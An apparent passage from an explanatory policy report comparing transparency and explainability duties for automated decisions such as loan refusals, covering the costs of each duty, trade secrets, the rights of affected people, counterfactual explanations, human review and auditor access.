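total cost = fixed cost + (number of explanations × cost of each)

The cost of each varies enormously. Suppose the lender must explain all 5,000 of its refusals, and staff time costs the €32 an hour that Renda and colleagues used:

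| How the lender explains a refusal | Staff time for each | Staff cost for 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A program changes one factor at a time, reruns the scoring model and fills in a letter | None | None |
| An employee also checks each letter | 15 minutes | €40,000 |
| An analyst traces the word "refused" inside a language model | 2 hours | €320,000 |
| An analyst traces every token of a 400-token letter from a language model | 400 hours | €64 million |

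The 15-minute figure is invented, and the tracing times come from the 2025 work on attribution graphs, so AI tools may have shortened them since. But the gap between a scoring model and a language model is too wide for changes in these figures to close. Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* reviews research warning that tailored explanations for every decision may quickly become intractable. One proposal is to give everyone a general description of the system and reserve tailored explanations for decisions above some level of risk. The warning seems right for language models but is probably too pessimistic for scoring models, especially if people have to request an explanation. If only one refused applicant in twenty did so, checking the letters would cost €2,000.

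Good outcome evidence can also be expensive. A claim of less than one failure in a million uses would need three million trials without a failure, which would cost €3 million at one euro each. The lender would have to lend to some of the applicants it would normally refuse to learn whether they would repay. If it made 100 trial loans of €5,000 each and 40 borrowers repaid nothing, it would lose €200,000.

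### Records and personal data

A company that has to explain individual decisions needs to keep each applicant's inputs and the model version for as long as the applicant can ask for an explanation. If it only has to disclose approval rates, it can delete much of the underlying data after calculating them. Beaudouin and colleagues call logs one of the most straightforward sources of later explanations, but a very costly one. They cite a proposed recorder for self-driving cars that could hold only the last three hours of driving. The lender needs far less storage. Each row holds 20 factors, a score and a version number, and all 10,000 rows would fit in an ordinary spreadsheet.

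Companies that answered the Commission's consultation had other worries about keeping records. They said that developers try many versions of the data and software, nobody could recreate some of the datasets behind existing systems, and keeping data could conflict with people's right to have it erased. Privacy law does constrain record-keeping. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made telecom companies keep traffic data for up to two years.

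Deleting records can defeat both duties. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of airport gates that compare a traveller's face with her passport and, for privacy, store nothing. A rejected traveller can't find out why, and nobody can check whether the gates reject people with some skin colours more often than others.

Outcome evidence creates a privacy problem that a causal account often avoids. The lender can't compare approval rates by ethnicity without knowing or estimating its applicants' ethnicity, and some companies complained that the GDPR often stops them from collecting such data. But the lender needs only one applicant's file and the model to find out whether a postcode caused that person's refusal.

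### Limits on models and on later decisions

A duty to publish results leaves a company free to use any model, although bad results may embarrass it into changing one. An explainability duty can rule some models out. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of money laundering, citing estimates that criminal transfers amount to 1–2% of the world's GDP and that authorities seize less than 1% of them. Banks give explainability as one reason for not adopting better detection systems. If that reason is genuine, the explainability duty harms the victims of crime, while the banks might even save money.

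Lenders probably lose little accuracy by using interpretable models, since good ones now roughly match black boxes on tabular data. A larger loss is more plausible where a system has to read free text or trace money through a large network of accounts.

Giving a reason also commits a company, to some extent, to applying the same rule later. If the lender tells an applicant that one repaid loan would have got her approved, she can reasonably complain if she repays one and the lender refuses her again. Beaudouin and colleagues count this as a cost, because the old rule may no longer make sense if circumstances change. For the applicant, the commitment is a large part of the benefit, since approval rates don't commit the lender to any decision in her case.

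### Trade secrets and people who game the system

Approval rates reveal very little about how a model works, since models 1 and 2 have identical rates but different rules. Each explanation, however, reveals part of the rule. One letter saying that a different postcode would have led to approval reveals most of model 2, and a competitor could learn a good deal about a more complicated model by collecting thousands of letters. Beaudouin and colleagues add that too much transparency could hurt small competitors more than big ones.

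They also warn that explaining how a fraud detector works could help criminals evade it. If a bank announced that it flags transfers above €10,000, launderers would send €9,900.

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, doubt that secrecy is a good answer to gaming. They cite Rudin's argument that attempts to game a well-designed system serve its purpose. Someone who clears her overdraft to raise her credit score becomes a better risk. People can't change some factors, such as their past record. Poor proxies are the easiest to game, and Busuioc and colleagues give the example of a system that used people's water use to look for benefit fraud. Model 2 has the same weakness, since an applicant could give her sister's address, while under model 1 she would have to repay a loan. The argument works less well for money laundering, because someone who sends €9,900 to avoid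 detection is still laundering money.

### Showing secrets only to an authority or court

Since 2025, EU data protection law has had a procedure for trade secrets that avoids a choice between full disclosure and none. The Court of Justice of the European Union set it out in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case of the refused phone contract. It works like this:

1. The company says which of the information it would have to give the person contains a trade secret or other people's personal data.
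2. It hands that information to the data protection authority or a court.
3. The authority or court weighs the person's right to an explanation against the rights of the company and of those other people.
4. It decides how much the person may see, which can be all of the contested information or part of it.

A person's access to information must be weighed against business secrecy case by case. An Austrian law generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret, and the Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. Protecting secrets may limit what a person learns, but it should not lead to a refusal to tell her anything.

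Confidential access spares the company much of the harm of exposure, because competitors and launderers learn nothing and the authority's staff have a legal duty of secrecy. The argument that an explanation would reveal a trade secret therefore loses most of its force when the model is shown only to a supervisor, though it keeps some when the model is shown to the applicant.

The procedure moves work to the public sector. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts further questions about when and how companies should consult authorities, and a heavier burden on those authorities. A company can copy a neural network's parameters onto a disk in minutes, but an authority would need engineers to learn anything from them. The Commission expected each EU country to need between one and 25 full-time staff to supervise compliance with the whole AI Act.

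The procedure also doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the explanation. The Court of Justice told authorities and courts to weigh the interests, but did not require them to test whether the company's information was accurate. An authority that examined model 2 would quickly notice that the rule doesn't mention loan history, but a busy one might settle the secrecy dispute without examining the model.

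### When the organisation that owes an explanation lacks the evidence

If the lender bought its model, the lender may have to give applicants explanations that only the provider has the evidence for. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, describes this as common. Companies often log what goes into and comes out of an AI service, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, settings or thresholds behind a particular result. Those details may belong to several suppliers, and a supplier may have replaced the model since.

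In the Commission's estimates, Renda and colleagues recognised that a company building another firm's AI component into its product might lack the training data and records, but they chose to cost only cases where the company could supply everything itself.

Busuioc and colleagues found the same gap in government. The Netherlands Court of Auditors reported that ministries knew little about algorithms they had outsourced. A minister responsible for one such algorithm had no information on its quality and referred the auditors to the supplier. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background, and officials told victims that they could not access its inputs.

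If the lender, as deployer, can send altered files to the provider's service, it can find out whether a postcode mattered without seeing inside the model. The cost depends on the contract, which might also forbid such tests. At ten cents a score, rerunning one file with a different postcode would cost ten cents. Testing a 20-factor model on one applicant, changing the factors alone and in pairs, would take 19,200 edits and cost €1,920.

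The lender has the records of approvals and refusals, while the provider may know only how the model performed in its own tests. The provider would therefore need the lender's cooperation to meet a duty to publish real-world results, just as the lender needs the provider's cooperation to explain refusals.

Busuioc and colleagues suggest that public authorities refuse to buy high-risk systems unless the provider gives up its secrecy. A ministry may have enough bargaining power to insist on this, but a small lender probably doesn't. A law that puts the duty only on the lender may therefore make it responsible for information it can't obtain.

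### Liability for a wrong disclosure

Explanations give a company more chances to break the law than disclosures do. If the lender runs model 2 but gives loan history as the reason for its decisions, it has made 5,000 false statements, and each could be a separate breach of the GDPR or US credit rules. An incorrect table of approval rates is a single mistake, although it could mislead many more people.

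Accurate disclosures carry risks too. An impact ratio of 0.67 may prompt a discrimination claim, and a truthful letter about model 2 would give an applicant evidence that the lender ignored her finances. These risks fall mainly on lenders whose conduct is questionable, so they are a weak argument against either duty.

### When explaining means revealing less

Busuioc and colleagues argue that AI policy has gradually replaced disclosure with explanation, and that companies benefit. Under disclosure, outsiders see the documents, data or model and draw their own conclusions. Under explanation, the company keeps these secret and describes them instead. The company has a strong interest in what outsiders conclude, it chooses what to mention, and outsiders have nothing to check the description against. When the European Central Bank came under pressure to be more open, it similarly argued that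 transparency includes structuring information so that the public can understand it, which let the bank control what it released.

This criticism was of the draft AI Act, which gave affected people no right to information about a system. The final Act added Article 86, but the deployer still describes the "main elements" of the decision in its own words, so the criticism still largely applies.

The opposing view, that explanation is always the heavier duty, has considerable support. As described above, explanation can involve extra design work, records of every decision, effort that grows with the number of people and sometimes a ban on the preferred model. A company that publishes approval rates may face none of these.

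Each view is right about a different kind of explanation. If nobody can test the lender's letters, it can send all 5,000 applicants the same paragraph about loan history, which costs almost nothing and reveals nothing. The lender would much prefer this to publishing a table of approval rates showing that group B is approved less often, as Busuioc and colleagues predict. If a supervisor can rerun refused applications, the lender has to keep the inputs and the model version, find the real cause and state it correctly. Explanation then usually costs more than disclosure, but not always, because a tested explanation from a small scoring model can cost far less than evidence that a chatbot almost never fails.

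Busuioc and colleagues want outsiders to see training data, source code and models, not only published results. They accept that most citizens would not understand this material, so they rely on journalists, researchers and regulators to examine it and report problems. Giving regulators confidential access would meet only part of this demand, because journalists and researchers would still be excluded.

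Their warning matters most when true explanations are most expensive, because a company then saves the most by supplying an untested one. At €32 an hour, a fully traced 400-token letter from a language model would cost €12,800. The model could write a plausible letter of the same length for a few cents at most, and the applicant could not tell which one she had received.

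## What does a person affected by a decision need?

A refused loan applicant may want to be approved next time, or she may want the lender to reverse the refusal. A true account of what caused the refusal usually helps with the next application. It is often not enough to get the refusal reversed, because it shows which factors the lender's model relied on but not whether the model was wrong about her. Seeing her own file or having a chance to add facts the model did not use may help her more, but neither a duty to disclose what the system does nor a duty to explain its outputs provides these. Some philosophers doubt that she has a right to an explanation at all and would judge automated decisions by their results instead.

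### The case for a right to explanation

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a model that rated teachers and helped the city decide whom to fire. Vredenburgh (2022) writes in *The Right to Explanation* that the model was complex and proprietary, and that teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs.

A right restricts what decision-makers may do, so Vredenburgh sets three conditions for accepting a new one. It must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

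People affected by a decision have an interest in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. They need to have a say in the rules they live under, adjust their behaviour to those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. This matters most in institutions that hold power over people who can't realistically avoid them, such as courts and welfare offices. Private companies can also be such institutions if they control something people need for an ordinary life, such as credit in many countries.

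Perhaps people need only some evidence of wrongdoing, which is easier to provide than an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, used that clue to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that she was rejected for a job because of her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer treats it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor one, so she needs to be told the employer's reasons before she can object to them.

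The right Vredenburgh proposes would give people a general description of the rules, the reasons for those rules, and general knowledge about causes, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay. It would not give them the causal history of a particular decision, so it isn't quite an explainability duty. If the invented lender ran model 2, which uses only postcode type, it would have to state and defend that rule, and any applicant could then work out her own result. If it ran a complicated model, the applicant would get a simplified version of the rules that might be wrong about her case.

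Knowing a system's general rules can still be very useful. The Australian government sent welfare recipients debt notices based on calculations by a program that divided each person's yearly income equally between fortnights. A seasonal worker who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, and so to have claimed benefits she was not entitled to. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the program had handled their own case.

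Vaassen argues more directly for disclosing causes, using the example of a government that uses an algorithm called GOV-1 to fill all its jobs. GOV-1 picks better candidates than any human or machine alternative, it is fair, and rejected candidates can ask for a second opinion. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who wants a government job can't tell whether to aim for high grades or an exchange programme, or whether she should have given up her role in the student union for an extra maths course. So even a reliable, fair system can undermine people's autonomy, their ability to shape their lives according to their own goals.

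To plan, the student needs to know which changes to her application would reliably change the result. She can ignore tiny effects that hold only for a few unusual candidates. She needs several options, because the change an algorithm treats as smallest may be the hardest for her to make. She also needs them before she applies, since a letter sent after a rejection comes too late for the choices she has already made.

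### The case for judging outcomes

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that explanations would be good to have, but doubts that people have a right to them. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People want explanations so that they can check decisions for fairness, protect their autonomy and spot harm to society.
2. An explanation has to identify factors that made a difference to the decision, at a level of detail that suits the person's purpose.
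3. Sometimes only a reason will do, meaning the motive or justification for using a factor.
4. Opaque systems may be unable to supply the factors, and it is unclear whether they have reasons at all.
5. Supplying such explanations would be a heavy burden, and a right exists only if the benefits justify the burden.

A person affected by a decision may need to know why a factor was used, as well as which factor caused the decision. Suppose a bank turns down a mortgage application because the applicant has no long-term loan history. This is a true cause, and knowing it shows her what to change. But she can't tell from it whether the bank uses loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing or merely because it correlates with being rich. The second basis is arguably less fair and could entrench inequality.

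Taylor thinks asking an automated system for its reasons makes as little sense as asking a cloud why it rained. The alternative is to look at the effects of its decisions. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to object to it, however it works internally. Taylor compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think.

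Taylor cites the philosopher Alex John London, who pointed out in 2019 that many clinical recommendations rest on strong evidence even though nobody can explain well why they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. On this view, it is misguided to demand an explanation of every automated clinical decision when medicine has never met that standard.

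### How well does that case hold up?

Direct tests can usually find the relevant factors in a scoring model, but only some of them in a large language model. The claim that opaque systems can't supply these factors, which Taylor calls an open empirical question, is therefore too broad.

The point about reasons is right about the model, but it matters less than it seems because the applicant can ask for the lender's reasons instead. The lender chose to give the model postcodes, and it can defend that choice or admit that it has no defence. Taylor recognises that a system may reflect its owner's reasons, but objects that companies usually keep these secret. A law can end that secrecy, and Taylor agrees that people could reasonably ask a more open company for its reasons. If the model found a pattern that nobody chose, the lender may be able to say only that the pattern predicts repayment, but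 the applicant can challenge that answer too.

A right to know the main causes of a refusal would not require unprecedented scrutiny, since American lenders have had to state their principal reasons for about fifty years. Testing those causes also takes little effort for a small scoring model, though not for a language model. Taylor argues that a right to explanation would require far more scrutiny than anyone ever applied to actuaries or bank managers, but this is true only of a right to every reason behind every rule.

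London's argument works only against demands to explain the mechanism. A trial can show that a drug works without showing how, and an explanation of a loan refusal can likewise identify a cause without describing the mechanism. The comparison with medicine is therefore a good reason not to demand every internal step of the lender's model, but it doesn't justify ignoring whether the applicant's postcode affected the decision. Lending also differs from medicine in ways that make good average results less reassuring. Doctor and patient usually both want the patient to recover, while a lender may gain from hiding why it refused someone. A patient can often notice that a treatment has failed, but nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

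Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve fairness, autonomy and the other goals. It would probably serve fairness between groups well, since comparing approval rates can reveal a gap that no single refusal letter shows. Vredenburgh also relies on such figures, noting that under US discrimination law an employer must justify its hiring practice when the statistics show a troubling pattern.

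Good outcomes do the least to support people's autonomy. GOV-1 has excellent outcomes by design, but its candidates still can't plan. Good averages also don't show whether one person's case was a mistake. Suppose the lender made trial loans to some of the people it would normally refuse, and one in ten repaid. About 500 of its 5,000 refusals would then have been mistakes, but a refused applicant couldn't tell from this whether hers was one of them. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) similarly object to Taylor that assessing only the effects of automated decisions on society leaves out the individual's ability to act.

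### Changing oneself or contesting the decision

Explanations can help a person respond to a decision in two ways. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which means changing oneself to get a different result, from contesting, which means showing that the result was wrong. After being refused a loan, a person seeking recourse accepts that she was a bad risk and asks how to become a better one, while a person contesting the refusal maintains that she would have repaid.

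Suppose the lender runs model 2 in a town where people with good loan histories live in both kinds of neighbourhood. The lender refuses a woman who has repaid every loan, because she has the wrong postcode. The only change she could make to satisfy the model is to move house, which wouldn't make her any more likely to repay. She would do much better to contest the refusal.

Advice about recourse can have drawbacks even when it is correct. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk imagines a child protection system that lists what parents would have to do to keep their child, such as clean the house, start mental health treatment or move. The parents gain some power over the result, but the state gains power over their private lives. They can't examine whether the advice makes sense, and because they could lose their child, they have little choice but to follow it. The advice also places the problem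 with the parents, when the fault might be in the system.

To contest a decision, a person needs a standard for calling it wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues use the decision-maker's own aims, since most disputes never reach a court and people settle them by negotiation. A lender wants to approve people who will repay, but it can't see the future, so it sets a minimum probability. The right decision on the evidence is then:

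approve if p(x) > τ

Here x stands for the applicant's true details, p(x) is the real probability that someone with those details repays, and τ is the lender's minimum. But the lender knows neither p nor, for certain, x. Its actual decision is:

approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is what the file contains. The refusal can therefore be wrong because the estimate is off or because the file is. If the lender's minimum is 50% and the woman's real probability is 60%, the refusal was wrong on the evidence, even if she would later have lost her job and defaulted.

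### Why explanations reveal only errors somewhere nearby

Many researchers hope people will catch mistakes by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tried this on a German dataset of 1,000 credit records. They trained a large decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, and searched for counterfactual explanations of its refusals. The tree rejected one applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have approved her if she had asked for 38 more.

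This result is absurd, and the model is clearly wrong. But the error could be either that it refuses her at 1,344 or that it would approve her at 1,382. If the error is the approval, she has found a fault in the model but still has no claim to the loan.

An example simplified from their proofs shows how this happens. Suppose a model estimates each applicant's probability of repaying a loan, but doubles every low probability, and approves anyone it puts above 50%. An applicant with a real probability of 20% gets an estimate of 40%, so the model refuses her. Someone very similar, with a real probability of 26%, gets an estimate of 52% and is approved. The first applicant can truthfully complain that the model would have approved someone very similar, but the lender should have refused them both, because their real probabilities were well below 50%.

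LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case, is even less useful to her. For the same German applicant, it gave the requested amount a positive weight, which implies that asking for more made her a better risk. If common sense is right that asking for more doesn't make her a better risk, and the formula fits well enough, some of the model's probabilities near her case must be wrong. But the decision can still be right. If the model estimates a 10% chance that she will repay and the true chance is 20%, it is still correct to refuse her.

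Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, has the same limitation as counterfactuals. One such rule, for a smaller tree trained on the same data, covered people who had certain types of current account and wanted a loan for longer than 31.5 months. The tree refused all 83 such people in the training records. Freiesleben and colleagues compared this with a plausible rule that people with enough savings should get long loans. Ten people fell under both rules, so the tree and the savings rule can't both be right about them, but this doesn't show that any particular applicant was wrongly refused. If the savings rule is correct and covers an applicant's case, her refusal was wrong, but she could have shown that from the savings rule without Anchors.

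All of this assumes that common sense is right, which it often isn't. For example, a very high income may come from unstable self-employment, so a higher income may not always help, even though people expect it to.

### When one counterfactual is enough

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out ethical objections, such as discrimination, where a counterfactual can achieve more. Huang and Grote give the example "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview." A rejected candidate who learns this doesn't have to prove she was the best candidate, because the employer had no right to consider her race.

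The woman with the wrong postcode is in a similar position. If she learns that model 2 would have approved her with the other postcode type, she can object that EU rules require lenders to assess people on their financial circumstances. The objection stands even if postcodes predict repayment very well.

Huang and Grote also set a lower standard. They ask whether information shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether it justifies reversing the decision. This difference explains much of their apparent disagreement. The applicant who should have asked for 38 more has good grounds for a review but not for a reversal.

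Getting the right counterfactual is difficult. Suppose an employer would have hired Kenji if he had one more year of experience, and would also have hired him if he were white. An employer that can choose which one to disclose will send him the first, which helps him with his next application but doesn't help him contest this decision. One counterfactual rarely serves both purposes, because recourse generally depends on factors a person can change, while discrimination claims mostly concern factors they can't.

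Sending every relevant counterfactual becomes impractical as the number of forbidden factors grows, because combinations of factors must be tested too. A model might still reject a Black woman if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were. Even if each factor has only two values, two factors produce three combinations to test, and ten produce 1,023. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people choose and run a limited number of tests, since unlimited tests could let someone copy the model or infer private information about other people.

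### Three stronger kinds of evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a lender's decision even by its own standards: conflicting predictions from equally good models, incorrect data and neglected facts.

Because training depends partly on chance, a lender could usually have ended up with a different model that was just as good. Suppose the lender repeats its training process 100 times, and 70 of the resulting models refuse an applicant while 30 approve her. If approval is the right answer, 70% of the models are wrong about her. If refusal is right, 30% are wrong. Either way, the process gets her case wrong at least 30% of the time:

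chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse)

This doesn't help the original refused applicant, who has a poor loan history and the wrong postcode. All four models refuse her, so the lower bound is zero. The woman with a good history and the wrong postcode has a much better case. Model 1 (history only) and model 4 (either factor is enough) approve her, while model 2 (postcode only) and model 3 (both required) refuse her. If the lender's process produces the four models equally often, the lower bound is 50%. The lender can't argue that its past records support model 2, because all four models fit those records perfectly.

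Whether this justifies a reversal is less clear. The bound describes the training process, not her refusal. If 70 models refuse someone and 30 approve her, refusal may well be the right answer. A split vote seems a good reason to have a person review the case rather than to grant the loan automatically. The lender could also have a legitimate reason to prefer one model, and training 100 acceptable ones costs money.

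Incorrect data make a simpler and stronger case. Suppose the original applicant did repay her earlier loans, but the credit agency confused her with someone else. She proves this, the lender corrects the file and reruns the model, and under model 1 or 4 she gets the loan. The lender can hardly object without questioning its own model. Under model 2, correcting her history changes nothing. If the lender has falsely blamed her history, she may spend months correcting an entry the model never uses, while nobody notices a mistake in her postcode type that, if corrected, would have changed the decision.

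An explanation is an inefficient way to find mistakes in the records behind a decision. Huang and Grote imagine that a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual about that ratio would alert her to the error, but the bank might send her one about a different factor. Showing her the file and asking whether it is correct would be easier and more reliable.

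Neglected facts are ones the model doesn't use. Suppose 30% of people with a poor loan history repay, so a lender that requires at least a 50% chance of repayment refuses them. But among those who have since cleared their debts and held a steady job for two years, 70% repay. If the applicant belongs to that group, the lender was right to refuse her based on the facts the model considered, but would have approved her if the model had considered everything the lender could have known. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the probabilities are accurate, considering more facts can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions.

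Huang and Grote give a similar medical example. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The model may be right about 95% of patients, but he has a specific reason to think he is in the other 5%.

In practice, the lender rarely has a figure like the 70%, so the applicant has to argue that her new job makes repayment more likely. Someone at the lender needs the time and authority to decide whether she is right, because a scoring model can't use a fact that has no place in its input. A person can weigh new evidence, as when a professor who suspects a student of cheating looks at her drafts and notes and changes his mind. Freiesleben and colleagues think extra evidence matters most when the model predicts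 poorly or its prediction about the person is uncertain.

### Can people use what they get?

Even good evidence does little for someone who lacks the time or knowledge to use it. Edwards and Veale have warned of this since the early debates about the GDPR. In *Slave to the Algorithm*, they feared that the search for a right to explanation might be "at best distracting". In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they describe a "transparency fallacy", in which people get the illusion of a remedy instead of substantive help. They argue that privacy law has long placed an unreasonable burden on the average person by relying on individual rights. They think the fallacy is made worse because useful information about algorithms is easier to produce than most people assume.

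The warning applies to the lender, which could send 5,000 truthful letters and never reverse a refusal, because most people would read the letter and give up. Behm's complaint depended on a tip from a friend and on his father's profession. Edwards and Veale want more attention given to impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on people's behalf, though they don't reject individual rights.

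Those who defend explanations mostly accept the problem and propose giving people help. Vredenburgh would provide free experts and advocates, like the caseworkers in a welfare office. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices that cited a "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to ask which document or signature was missing. A caseworker who sees many refusals can also spot a pattern that no single applicant could.

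Huang and Grote compare the caseworker to a doctor. A patient with a headache knows her own habits but not which of them matter, and the doctor knows what to ask. Behm knew about his disorder and his good record in earlier jobs, but he might not have thought to check whether the personality test had led to his rejection. Giving the lender's applicants this help would not be very expensive. If one in twenty asked for an hour of it, the total would be €8,000 at the €32 an hour used in the European Commission's cost study.

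Pamuk warns that technical explanations give power to the people who can interpret them, and that in government these are often contractors from the companies that built the system. They can choose what to leave out. A caseworker employed by the lender would have the same conflict of interest.

### Evidence that belongs to neither duty

Much of what would help the applicant falls outside both duties:

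| What she could use | What it could establish | Which duty provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and error rates | How the lender treats groups, and how often it is wrong | Transparency |
| Tested causes of her refusal | What to change, or that the lender used a forbidden factor | Explainability |
| A check of her file against the facts | That the lender judged her on false data | Neither |
| Predictions from equally good models | That her result depended on an arbitrary choice | Neither |
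| New facts about her situation | That the model missed something important | Neither |
| The lender's reasons for its rule | Whether the rule is acceptable | Neither |

An explainability duty nearly lets her check her file, because nobody can repeat a test of what caused the decision without the values the model received. But the test doesn't show whether those values are true. If her file contained someone else's poor loan history, the test would still correctly show that this history caused the refusal.

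Taylor found that a bare list of causes leaves out the reasons for the rule, and Pamuk wants governments to give those reasons for whole systems. Officials would have to explain in ordinary language why a system pursues its particular goal and how it distributes benefits and burdens. The public could then judge those choices by political standards. For a child protection system, disclosing that a parent's postcode or shopping habits raised the score isn't enough, because even if that is a true cause, it doesn't make sense of the decision to investigate the family.

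The applicant also needs someone with the power to change the result. Vredenburgh points out that a person who learns why the state denied them benefits still can't overturn the denial if there is no appeals process.

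## What do auditors and supervisors need to find and fix faults?

Auditors and supervisors can often notice a fault in an AI system from its results, and can sometimes stop the harm without learning more. But they generally need to know at least part of the cause to choose a lasting repair or to predict what the system will do in untested conditions.

Suppose the invented lender runs model 2, which uses only postcode type. Its supervisor sees the approval rates of 60% and 40%, finds by testing that postcodes cause the refusals, and orders the lender to stop using them. The lender switches to model 1, which uses only loan history. Both models approve the same people in the 10,000 old records, so a supervisor who looked only at those results would think the repair had failed. The lender then opens its branch in the town where people with good loan histories live in both kinds of neighbourhood.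 If 300 of the first 1,000 applicants there have a good history and the wrong postcode, model 1 approves all 300, whereas model 2 would have refused them. Anyone who knew which factor each model used could have predicted this difference, but no one could have predicted it from the old approval rates alone.

| Task | What outcome evidence provides | What a causal account adds |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a fault | Common faults, if someone measures the right result | Faults that have not yet affected any recorded result |
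| Finding the cause | Clues about where to look | The factor or internal step that made the difference |
| Choosing a remedy | Whether a remedy worked in the cases tested | Which remedies are worth trying, and which might only hide the fault |
| Predicting behaviour in new conditions | A good forecast if the new cases resemble the old ones | A forecast for unfamiliar cases, within the range that someone has tested |

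### Do explanations help people who review outputs?

Many companies have a person check each output before it takes effect. The reviewer mainly has to notice when the output is wrong, and an explanation might help.

Early experiments with explanations were mostly disappointing. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) recounts a 2021 finding by Bansal and colleagues that teams who saw an AI system's explanations sometimes deferred to it blindly. A 2022 meta-analysis found that explanations based on features or rules often added nothing to the prediction alone. Exceptions included an experiment at an art festival in which explanations helped people pick mushrooms.

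Explanations in fluent prose might work better than lists of features. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this on 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Each participant judged 20 cases, predicting either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw predictions by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which were right about 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the predictions, and the rest also saw neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations written by GPT-4o.

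The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy (p = 0.44, so chance alone would produce differences at least this large 44% of the time). But people followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. Much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Of the people who saw only the prediction, 30% were more accurate than the AI, compared with 22.5% and 23.8% in the two groups given persuasive explanations. This drop could be due to chance.

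GPT-4o is now an old model. Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and expect similar results, but they have not repeated the experiment. More importantly, nobody checked whether the explanations matched what the model had computed, so the experiment tested fluent text rather than causal accounts. True accounts might not have helped much either, because a reviewer who learns that the prediction depended on a student's absences still has to decide whether the student will pass.

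Explanations seem to help more when the reader can check them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that written explanations gave the best performance on verbal logic problems. On visual problems, most of the gain came from the AI's prediction itself, and no kind of extra support was significantly better than another. This is probably because a reader can follow a logical argument step by step and spot a mistake. A loan officer can't check an explanation this way, because nobody knows yet whether the applicant will repay.

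Human review has also done badly without explanations. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. The fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. In a summary of the study, EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. One possible reason is that discrimination is often a pattern across many cases, and a reviewer who sees one loan refusal at a time can find each one reasonable.

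*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, also questioned human review as a safeguard. They suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more.

One way to organise that accountability is to have people question the model as a whole instead of its outputs one by one. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) describes guidance of this kind that US bank supervisors issued in 2011. Banks were to document their data, design choices and assumptions, test their models' accuracy, and arrange "effective challenge", the guidance's term for criticism from independent staff with enough influence to get a model changed. According to the paper, explanation tools suit this work well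 because a critic can use an unreliable explanation as a lead and then test it, whereas a company can't safely use one to prove that it obeyed a precise rule.

### What can auditors learn from inputs and outputs?

What auditors can find depends heavily on their access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares several kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs and read the outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect and alter the model's parameters and activations. "Outside-the-box" access gives them materials beyond the model itself, such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

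Black-box tests can prove that a failure exists, but they can't cover enough inputs to rule out failures. They also can't show which part of a system caused a failure. If a chatbot refuses a harmless question, the refusal might come from the model or from a separate filter on its inputs and outputs, and the developer needs to know which one to repair. Casper and colleagues add that black-box tests offer little help with fixing failures. The main remedy these tests allow is to train the model on the failures found, which may correct those examples but leave the underlying problem in place.

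Development records can help an auditor find the source of a problem. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and abusive content that others had overlooked. An auditor who knows that a developer trained a system on the judgments of an unrepresentative group can test for the biases that group probably had.

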